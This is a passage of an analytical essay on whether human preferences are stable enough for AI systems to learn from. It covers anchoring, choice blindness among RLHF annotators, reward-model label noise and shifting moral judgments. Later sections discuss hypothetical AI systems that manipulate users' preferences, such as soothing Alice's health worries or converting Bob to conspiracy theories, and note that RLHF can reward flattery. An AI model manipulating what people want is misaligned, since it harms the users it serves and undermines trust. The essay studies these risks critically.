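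For an AI, getting wrong whether an experience is good or bad is worse than getting wrong how good or bad it is. An AI might record a mind copy as a benefit if it asks Ruth what she would pay for one, and as a harm if it asks what someone would have to pay her to accept one. Ariely and colleagues say, though, that they chose an ambiguous experience on purpose and that some experiences are plainly good or bad. They suspect that the wording of the question could sway people even more on big decisions such as marriage or emigration than on poetry, because these mix so many good and bad things, which is plausible but which they didn't test.

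### How much of the effect survives

These results came from one team, and other researchers have mostly found smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the product experiment at UCLA, using random numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers. They first asked 79 students for their selling prices (willingness to accept, or WTA) for six products. Students with the highest numbers asked about three times as much for a financial calculator as those with the lowest, but only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much for the other five products. When other students named buying prices (willingness to pay, or WTP), those with the highest numbers offered less for the calculator than those with the lowest. The correlations between anchors and buying prices were all close to zero, compared with 0.32 to 0.52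 in the original experiment.

Selling prices for six simple lotteries showed no significant anchoring effect. Fudenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that anchoring disappears with familiar things, which is a little hard to accept for lottery tickets. The instructions may also have contributed to this result, because they told everyone to find a price by starting at $100 and working down, which comes close to giving every participant the same anchor.

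Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 10-cent group asked for 19.6 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 25.2. The difference was 29%, compared with 50% in the original, and was not statistically significant. The main analysis in both studies counted any answer above 100 cents as 101. Without that cap, the difference in the Bologna data disappeared.

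They argue that surprising first results deserve caution in general. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses in a field that are true, and suppose that a study detects a true effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. Then the chance that a significant result is true is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 - π)).

If π is 10%, this comes to 64%. It falls to 22% if ten teams look for the same effect and any one of them can announce it, then rises to 91% once two independent repeats succeed.

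The Bologna replication didn't clearly fail, though. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, pointed out that its data are too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a large one. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so the low anchor had little room to pull them down. Lengthening the noise from 10 to 60 seconds also raised prices less in Bologna (84%) than at MIT (134%), and in both places the effect of the anchor was roughly a third of the effect of length. They also found that selective reporting was unlikely to explain the original results, because the p-values were too low.

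*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), the latest meta-analysis specifically about prices, pooled 53 studies and found a moderate correlation between anchors and prices, weaker than in the early experiments. Financial incentives made no discernible difference, so low stakes probably don't explain the effect. Non-random anchors had more influence, but some of them carried real information, such as the price another person had paid. Someone who thinks better of a wine after learning its price isn't being arbitrary, so part of the pooled effect may have little to do with missing preferences.

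The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of all kinds of judgments, covers 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors and found an average difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias. But a tripling of prices looks like an outlier. Most of the selling prices at UCLA and the noise prices in Bologna suggest a difference of roughly 10% to 40% between low and high anchors, and some experiments found no effect.

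### Two people who pass the same check

Even an effect of 30% is a problem for a system that learns from prices. Suppose Ana and Joe have the same tastes, and either of them would consider anything from 35 to 60 cents acceptable for 30 seconds of the noise. An AI opens by asking Ana about a low payment and Joe about a high one. They then name these prices:

| | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
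|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 cents | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Joe | 26 cents | 52 cents | 78 cents |

The AI finds that both people's answers are consistent. Both want more money for longer noises, and in the same proportions. Neither person's preferences form a cycle, so nobody could run a money pump on them, as the experimenter could on the students who reversed their preferences between bets. A simple utility function fits each person exactly. It is the payment minus a price for the noise, where the price is 20 cents for Ana or 26 cents for Joe, multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the noise's length.

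Then someone offers 45 cents for 30 seconds of noise. The AI accepts on Ana's behalf, because she comes out 5 cents ahead, and refuses on Joe's, because he would be 7 cents short. If the AI had swapped their opening questions, it would have refused for Ana and accepted for Joe.

The check doesn't detect this because Ana would pass it whether or not she had a price in mind beforehand. Ariely and colleagues observe that a person who remembers all her earlier choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, whatever those choices were based on. They also cite a 1962 result by the economist Gary Becker that consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would still, as a group, buy less of a product when its price went up.

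The AI has still learned from the prices that Ana and Joe both dislike longer noises more, and presumably did before anyone asked. But to decide whether to accept an offer, it also needs to know how bad the noise is compared with other things, and the opening question influenced that comparison.

It could find out how much the opening question matters on average by varying it across many people. But it still wouldn't know what Ana would have said after a different question. It can't test this on her now, because she remembers saying 40 cents.

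## Swapped choices and inconsistent ratings in AI training data

Ana's later prices stay consistent with her first price because she remembers that price. People often remember their own choices less well, and they can fail to notice when someone swaps what they just chose for what they rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It could matter for RLHF because annotators compare many pairs of unfamiliar responses, and developers treat every click as a record of the annotator's preference.

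Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to show that people often don't notice when their choice has been swapped. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting everyone who mentioned a suspicion later. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

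Most participants then explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Others described the woman they had really picked, for example by praising the smile of someone who wasn't smiling. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap rated those explanations just as confident and detailed as the rest.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people were afraid to mention the swap. The effect also occurs with other senses. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) swapped samples of jam and tea, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

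People can miss swaps in their moral opinions as well as in their choice of jam. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with statements, including one that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale. They then secretly reversed two of the statements (so "forbidden" became "permitted") and asked people to explain their ratings. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale.

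### Annotators who defended the wrong response

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried a version of the trick on people comparing AI responses from HH-RLHF, a large public dataset of comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs. After some of their choices, a page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

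Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Each of the 50 participants saw four swaps, and 39 missed all of them. One participant, asked to compare responses about why people call Lucifer the morning star, chose one about the planet Venus. After a swap replaced it with a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised the replacement as specific and accurate.

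That participant had clearly adopted the wrong response, but most of the others showed no clear sign of doing so. Only 21% of the 200 justifications matched the response on the screen. Another 34.5% matched the response the person had originally chosen, even though they hadn't objected to the swap, and 35.5% were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Nine people who hadn't objected to any swaps described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. Language models initially sorted the justifications, which is a weakness, although Wu reports a manual check.

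A missed swap doesn't show that these annotators had no preferences. Suppose Joe compares AI responses and always prefers the shorter one. He clicks on it, the next page tells him that he picked the longer one, and he writes something polite and moves on. He may have forgotten which text he clicked on, or he may trust the page more than his memory, which is reasonable if the software has never misreported his choices before. He would still pick the shorter response if he saw both again tomorrow.

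The test can also suggest a preference where there was none. Ana might click on a text at random, remember which one it was, and object when she sees the other. So the trick tests whether people remember a choice and are willing to say the screen is wrong.

People often seem to keep part of their original preference after missing a swap. A third of Wu's justifications are evidence of this. In a large study of political opinions in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that people were less confident in swapped answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the swap. Hall and colleagues also declined to conclude that the moral attitudes they had reversed weren't real, because this would imply that half of Sweden had no articulated views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. That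 could still be true, but a missed swap is too weak a reason to believe it.

People's later choices are better evidence that their preferences are weak. Wu cites a 2014 experiment in which people who were handed the face they had rejected, as if they had chosen it, tended to favor that face in later choices. Someone who firmly preferred the original face shouldn't change her mind because she was misinformed about which one she chose. In Sweden, reversing people's answers to political questions also shifted how they intended to vote, though Rieznik and colleagues found no such shift in Argentina.

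Wu's study swaps choices after the click. Ordinary annotation has no such swap, so the dataset would contain the choice the person actually made. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. To find out how many labels would change, a researcher has to show people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also switched the preferred and rejected responses at random in up to half of the HH-RLHF training pairs, then trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in unaltered test pairs. The margin halved for the smaller model when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger model when about 33% were.

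Pairwise accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, barely detects this. It is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels corrupted, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of the difference. Suppose people choose A over B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 3. If 16% of the labels flip at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

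0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.806,

and the gap that fits 81% is only about 1.4. A is still ahead, though, and with enough data it stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which response is ahead.

Halving the margin weakens the training signal but doesn't by itself change which response the model ranks first. In practice, the ranking also got worse. With 30% of the labels corrupted, the smaller model ranked about 20% of the test pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on the original labels.

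Wu then tested whether this leads to worse responses, using a procedure called best-of-N. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A corrupted reward model selected the response it scored highest among the first N, with N doubling from 1 to 64, and the uncorrupted reward model graded that response. With clean labels, choosing from more responses raised the grade by 0.335. This gain shrank gradually as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption the reward model did no better than random selection. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N grew.

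These last two results are unsurprising. At 50% corruption, the labels are random and contain nothing to learn. The highest of 64 numbers will usually be higher than the highest of eight, even if the numbers are meaningless. But the warning is fair, since a developer who watched only the reward model's scores would think that selection was working. The grades come from a model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so they measure agreement with those labels, which may be poor.

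It is hard to say how poor the existing labels are. Wu's participants agreed with them only 56% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original annotators about 63% of the time. Wu takes the 63% figure to imply that 10–15% of the labels are wrong, but a simple calculation gives a higher error rate. If each pair has a better response, and each person independently identifies it with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 - q)². This equals 0.63 when q is about 0.75, so about a quarter of the labels would be wrong before Wu corrupted any.

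Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu corrupted the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both models lost nearly all their signal, but corrupting the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Annotators are presumably least sure about close pairs.

When Wu mildly pressured language models to reconsider a choice, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time, so replacing annotators with AI judges may not make ratings more consistent.

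These results all come from one author's work with 50 participants and reward models much smaller than those companies use, without any reinforcement learning. More importantly, corrupting labels simulates annotators' mistakes well, but it is a poor simulation of annotators who form their preferences on the spot. Flipping a label assumes that the original was correct, but if an annotator had no preference between two responses until asked to choose, neither label is wrong.

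### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have long faced this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions months apart. On several issues the answers looked almost random, which suggested that many people had no opinion and had answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

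Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that RLHF has the same problem, and that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response, with examples in which one person rated the same chatbot response more than once:

- **Non-attitudes.** The annotator has no view and answers because the task requires it. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Developers should exclude these answers or give them less weight.
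- **Constructed preferences.** The annotator forms a view from whatever stands out. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These contain some information, but need careful interpretation.
- **Measurement artifacts.** The annotator misunderstands the task or doesn't read properly. A chatbot repeated a question back word for word, and one person rated this at 1 and also at 47. The remedy is a better task or better screening.
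- **Genuine preferences.** The annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully settled. These are what RLHF needs.

A single rating could belong to any of the four types, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. Developers can repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare an annotator's answers to different questions about the same value. Repeating 5% of the questions would add about $250 to a $5,000 budget. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass all four checks, even if the developers meant something else.

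### The same response and the same request, rated twice

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rate chatbot responses, and some people rated the same response more than once. The researchers found that in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical prompts (20%), the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. In an appendix, they also report 55% for a much larger set of pairs. I wouldn't rely on either number. In more than half of the 136 pairs, the chatbot's responses weren't identical, and a person can like one answer to a question more than another without being inconsistent.

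The 44 pairs of ratings that shared the same prompt, response and model are more convincing. The ratings in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Their classification depended partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They therefore classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but careless use of the scale could also explain those differences. The researchers kept only ratings that differed by at least 15 points so, as they acknowledge, we can't use the 25 cases to estimate how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

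In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful various requests to an AI are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent:

| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | Ratings within 15 points | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
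| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The averages are more informative than this extreme case because they show when more annotators would help. For the app, many people's ratings changed with the wording, but in both directions, so the changes cancelled out. For the reactor, one wording scored 15 points higher on average, and more ratings of the same two sentences wouldn't remove that difference.

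Only one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters may not have seen them that way. The higher-rated reactor request mentions ignoring alarms, while the other is about maximising power output, which could sound like an ordinary engineering goal to someone who knows little about reactors. That person may have a stable view that reactor accidents are terrible but not realise that the second request could cause one.

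### Measuring inconsistency without repeated questions

The most quoted result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. But PluriHarms annotators never rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure inconsistency indirectly. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

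inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random samples of all her ratings

They treat a low ratio as a sign of structured preferences. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests, which they take to suggest weak or absent preferences.

This doesn't follow, because requests within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose Ana rates five privacy requests at 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, since some are trivial and others would help a stalker. If her ratings in other themes are equally spread out, her ratio is about 1, even if she would give the same ratings every time. Joe thinks privacy is sacred and rates all five between 85 and 95, while his ratings elsewhere vary widely, so his ratio is close to zero. A filter based on this ratio would remove Ana and keep Joe,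 although Ana is the one who distinguishes between the requests.

The same problem affects another finding, that annotators with below-median ratios rated requests 13 points more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are biased towards leniency. But the measure itself could produce some of the correlation, because someone who rates everything in a serious theme as extremely harmful will tend to have both a high average rating and a low ratio.

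To see how filtering annotators by consistency affects verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing panels from all the annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some close votes would presumably change whichever half was removed. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can decide whether a request counts as harmful, but it doesn't show that the excluded annotators lacked preferences.

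### Weak preferences or none

When one response is clearly better than the other, Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to have stable preferences and the labels to record them. They are concerned about abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

A little direct evidence supports this distinction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days. They favoured the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better. But the sample is tiny, and about a quarter of even the strong preferences changed.

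A model can sometimes learn preferences from variable answers. An annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula represents as a reward gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for many constructed preferences, where different but legitimate considerations come to mind on different occasions. They make an exception for non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference, and for variation that follows features a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the options. More elaborate models of disagreement can represent these patterns, but a developer still has to decide which of them to treat as preferences.

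I think the first exception is less serious than it sounds. If annotators without a view chose at random, their labels would split evenly and the reward model would learn almost nothing from them. The labels do harm when these annotators all rely on the same cue. Developers can cancel the effect of position on the screen by shuffling the responses, but they can't do this for a confident tone, because the tone is part of the response. An annotator who keeps choosing the confident answer might like confidence, or she might have no view and be going by the most noticeable difference. Either way, she would choose the same answer if asked again, so a developer who trains on her choices, or corrects for them, is making a normative assumption about which it is.

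## Judgments that change over time: kidney allocation and AI influence

A person who gives the same answer twice in one afternoon may still give a different answer next week. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with a moral question. They showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes.

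Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. People could do up to five sessions, roughly two days apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. People who complete that many sessions are probably more careful than average, so the study may understate how much answers change.

Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so participants wouldn't recognise them. In the two easiest, one patient was better on seven of the eight features. In the two hardest, each patient was better on four. In one of medium difficulty, patient A didn't drink and had no convictions, but was obese and had no children. Patient B had three children and a normal weight, but had one drink a day and two convictions for violent crime. They were equal in every other way.

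Response stability is the share of times a person gives their more common answer when shown the same comparison repeatedly. If Ana sees this pair ten times and picks patient A eight times, her response stability for it is 0.8.

That covers only six comparisons, so Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers, with a weight for each feature. Then they had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

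model stability = (observed agreement - agreement expected by chance) / (1 - agreement expected by chance).

If Ana's two models agree on 85% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is 0.7. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict.

### How much people changed

On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. They were much more consistent than someone flipping a coin, who would depart from her more frequent answer about 34–38% of the time because random answers rarely split exactly in half. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of -0.12 between agreement and elapsed time.

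Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict answers they had held back. They compared people below the median on both kinds of stability with people above it on both. When each person had a separate neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. When a single language model learned from everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but that model was less accurate for every group.

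Inconsistent answers alone would produce part of this gap. If Ana departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, a model that has learned her usual answers perfectly will be wrong 20% of the time. Noisy answers also make the models from two sessions differ, even if Ana cares about the same things in both. The two kinds of stability were strongly correlated (0.65).

But for the unstable group, when the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, the errors increased with time in three of four tests. Constant noise wouldn't cause that, so either these people's priorities were shifting or their attention was fading.

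### A change of mind or a tired participant

The people who answered most consistently tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Suppose Ana starts out weighing children, waiting time, alcohol and criminal records, but by the fifth session considers only how many years of life the transplant would add. We couldn't tell from her choices whether she had concluded, after 240 comparisons, that nothing else should decide who lives, or had become bored and settled on the one number that is quick to compare.

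Timing her answers won't settle this, because people answer quickly both when they are bored and when they have a rule they believe in. The repeated comparisons won't settle it either. Her ten answers to one of them might be five As followed by five Bs. This order makes it unlikely that she was answering at random, but it fits a change of mind and a lapse in concentration equally well.

Keswani and colleagues think this is a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and suggest asking people for their reasons as well. That would probably help, although participants in the choice-swapping experiments gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

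The explanation determines which of Ana's judgments an AI should follow. If she was tired, the AI should follow the earlier ones, which she made while considering all the information. If she had worked out what she really thinks, it should follow the later ones. If she is still making up her mind, it should follow neither for now, and give her more cases or show her where she has contradicted herself. Averaging the two sets of judgments would give children about half the weight they had at first, a policy that Ana may never have held.

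Engineers have methods for some of these situations. One gives recent choices more weight, which suits a reasoned change of mind, and another limits the effect of noisy choices, which suits inattention. A developer who picks one is making a normative assumption about why Ana changed.

The study was limited in that it lasted days rather than years and asked laypeople to make hypothetical decisions that doctors might make differently. People's judgments seem likely to change more over longer periods, as they have children, fall ill or lose their religion.

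### When the AI causes the change

Nobody in the kidney study was trying to change Ana's mind. An AI she uses every day might change it, even if its developers never intended that, because changing what a person wants can be easier than giving her what she wants now.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

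To analyse such cases, they extend the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and one reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, meaning everything about her that affects how she judges things. This changes the model in two ways:

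- The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the AI's action can alter the person as well as the world.
- There is a separate reward function Rθ for each cognitive state, and it can score any step, including steps the AI takes while the person is in a different state.

The reward functions can therefore represent counterfactual preferences. Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, can say what he would want an AI to show him if he came to believe them. Carroll and colleagues give him roughly these scores for each step:

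| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | -100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | -100 | 100 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to normal. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20 and showing him theories earns -100 + 100 = 0, so the AI does nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing him theories earns -100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI shows him theories. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning work in much the same way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

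### Two steps, three answers

Judging by a person's initial, current and final preferences can lead to three different plans, even over two steps. Suppose Sam dreams of running a marathon, and an AI coach can either push him to train or leave him alone on each of two weekends. Sam doesn't know that he will hate training, and that once he has tried it he will hate running for good. Keen Sam gives a weekend of being pushed 5 and a weekend of being left alone 0. Once he hates running, he gives being pushed -10 and being left alone 2. The four possible plans then have these total scores:

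| Plan | Judged by initial Sam | Judged by Sam at each step | Judged by final Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone, leave alone | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Leave alone, push | 5 | 5 | -8 |
| Push, leave alone | 5 | **7** | -8 |
| Push, push | **10** | -5 | -20 |

One plan is to push Sam once and then leave him alone. Initial Sam is keen, so he scores the two weekends 5 + 0. Judged step by step, the plan gets 5 + 2, because keen Sam scores the first weekend and the Sam who hates running scores the second. Final Sam hates running, so he scores the two weekends -10 + 2.

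The coach therefore pushes Sam both times if it follows his initial preferences, pushes him once and then stops if it follows his current preferences, and never pushes him if it follows his final preferences. Final preferences are the odd case, because the coach's plan affects what Sam will prefer when he judges it. If the coach never pushes him, he stays keen and gives that plan 0, although he would have given 10 to being pushed twice. That 0 is still the best score the coach can get, because pushing Sam would turn him into someone who complains about it.

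In Bob's case, the same rule recommends the opposite kind of behaviour. If the AI has only one step, doing nothing scores 10 by the preferences Bob already has, while showing him a conspiracy theory scores 100 by the preferences he has after seeing it.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should do when preferences change. The last, ParetoUD, stands for "Pareto efficient" and "unambiguously desirable".

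| Definition | What the AI aims for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | A high score at each step from the person as she is then | It can pay to change her early so that she gives later steps high scores |
| Final reward | A high score for everything from the person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so it pays to win her over by any means |
| Initial reward | A high score for everything from the person at the start | The AI holds her to old preferences and may make her miserable |
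| Natural shifts reward | A high score at each step from the person she would have been without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that person's preferences, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, but without altering how her preferences develop | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | A high score for the next step only | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
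| Privileged reward | A high score from one cognitive state that somebody has chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | A plan that every version of her rates at least as highly as doing nothing, with no such plan better for one version and as good for the rest | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

Standard RLHF looks most like final reward, since annotators judge a response after reading it. It therefore rewards the model for flattering them or sounding authoritative if this makes them favour the response.

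An AI that ignores a person's later preferences can still change them. Initial Sam's favourite plan turns him into someone who hates running, even though the coach gains nothing from that change. The same can happen with any single set of preferences a developer picks, including idealised ones.

ParetoUD is the most cautious response to this. Keen Sam gives 0 to the plan of leaving him alone on both weekends, and the Sam who hates running gives it 4. Every plan that includes a push gets -8 or -20 from the Sam who hates running, so the coach has to leave him alone. That protects him from a bad experience, but a coach that can never push anyone who might resent it isn't very useful.

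Several of these definitions also depend on counterfactual preferences. Natural shifts reward depends on what Sam would have come to want without the AI, and ParetoUD depends on his preferences in every state the AI could put him in. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all of this, and argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion because the problem remains even with full knowledge. But if some of those preferences are ill-defined, as Ruth's preference about mind copying may be, there is no fact about them for the AI to know, and the definitions may not single out any plan.

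### The same numbers in a different story

A defender of real-time reward could argue that perhaps the AI should convert Bob, since he ends up far more satisfied as a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right. This assumes that 100 points from Bob before the conversion are worth as much as 100 points from him afterward. Using the scores this way also gives him a reason to exaggerate, both before and after. If he knew how the AI would use his scores, the original Bob could report -1,000 instead of -100, and the conspiracy theorist could respond with 10,000.

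The strongest argument in the paper, though, is that no formula could get every case right. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she won't want it then. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories.

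Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But a rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action has to treat them the same way, so it either turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or leaves Diana on the couch.

An obvious objection is that the model leaves out important facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument depends partly on the description being incomplete. They doubt that developers could ever elicit everything relevant from users, which is fair, but adding a few important facts might still help. They are also cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs without a complete theory, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change.

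### Fixed interests and constructed ones

One way to avoid the question of whose preferences count is to assume that a person's real interests stay fixed and only her behaviour is misleading. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) does this in a mathematical model of recommender systems. A woman wants calm music while she works, but songs by her favourite singer distract her and keep her listening longer. Her deliberate side decides whether to play a recommendation, and her impulsive side decides how long she listens. The music service maximises listening time, so it recommends the singer.

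She can teach the service what she wants by refusing the singer's songs, but then she misses out on some enjoyment now. If enough other users really do want the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

number of steps she looks ahead > value of calm music / (value of calm music - value of the singer)

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8, then unless she looks more than five recommendations ahead, she plays the singer every time and the service keeps recommending the singer. With a button for showing disinterest, she doesn't have to look as far ahead, even if pressing it is a nuisance. If pressing it is worth −1 to her, and calm music holds her attention for half as long as the singer does, she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead.

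Shirali doesn't test any of this on real users, but the suggestion is sensible because a button lets the service learn from something other than her listening time. However, the model assumes that her deliberate side is right and her impulsive side is wrong. That is a reasonable normative assumption about someone trying to work, but it doesn't help with Sam, whose deliberate view of running changes.

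Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, instead treat preferences as something people partly form by interacting with AI. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should limit how an AI influences people rather than try to prevent all influence.

They propose five limits. The AI shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values. When she looks back on what happened, she should endorse it. Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from the path they would have taken under some baseline. On average, the AI shouldn't increase her factual errors. And when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

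Unlike the scores alone, the limit on factual errors can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. It rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories, assuming they are false, but allows the trainer to nudge Diana. However, it applies only to factual beliefs, and an AI can change what someone values without telling her anything false. Kanwal and Tran have her judge the result by her final preferences, which the AI may have shaped, so requiring her endorsement has the same weakness as final reward.

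That makes the limit on how far and how fast preferences can move especially important. The change has to be measured against a baseline, which might be no AI at all, or a human tutor if the AI is teaching. Kanwal and Tran leave open which baseline to use and how much change to allow. They also acknowledge that preserving someone's existing path is a poor goal if that path involves addiction or violence. A tight limit could protect Bob from a slow conversion, but it could also stop an AI tutor from getting a bored pupil interested in chemistry.

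## Inferring what an imperfect planner wants from its behaviour

Developers have to find out what a person wants before they can limit how an AI changes it, and much of the evidence is her behaviour. The standard way to use that evidence is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies the reward function and the agent learns how to behave.

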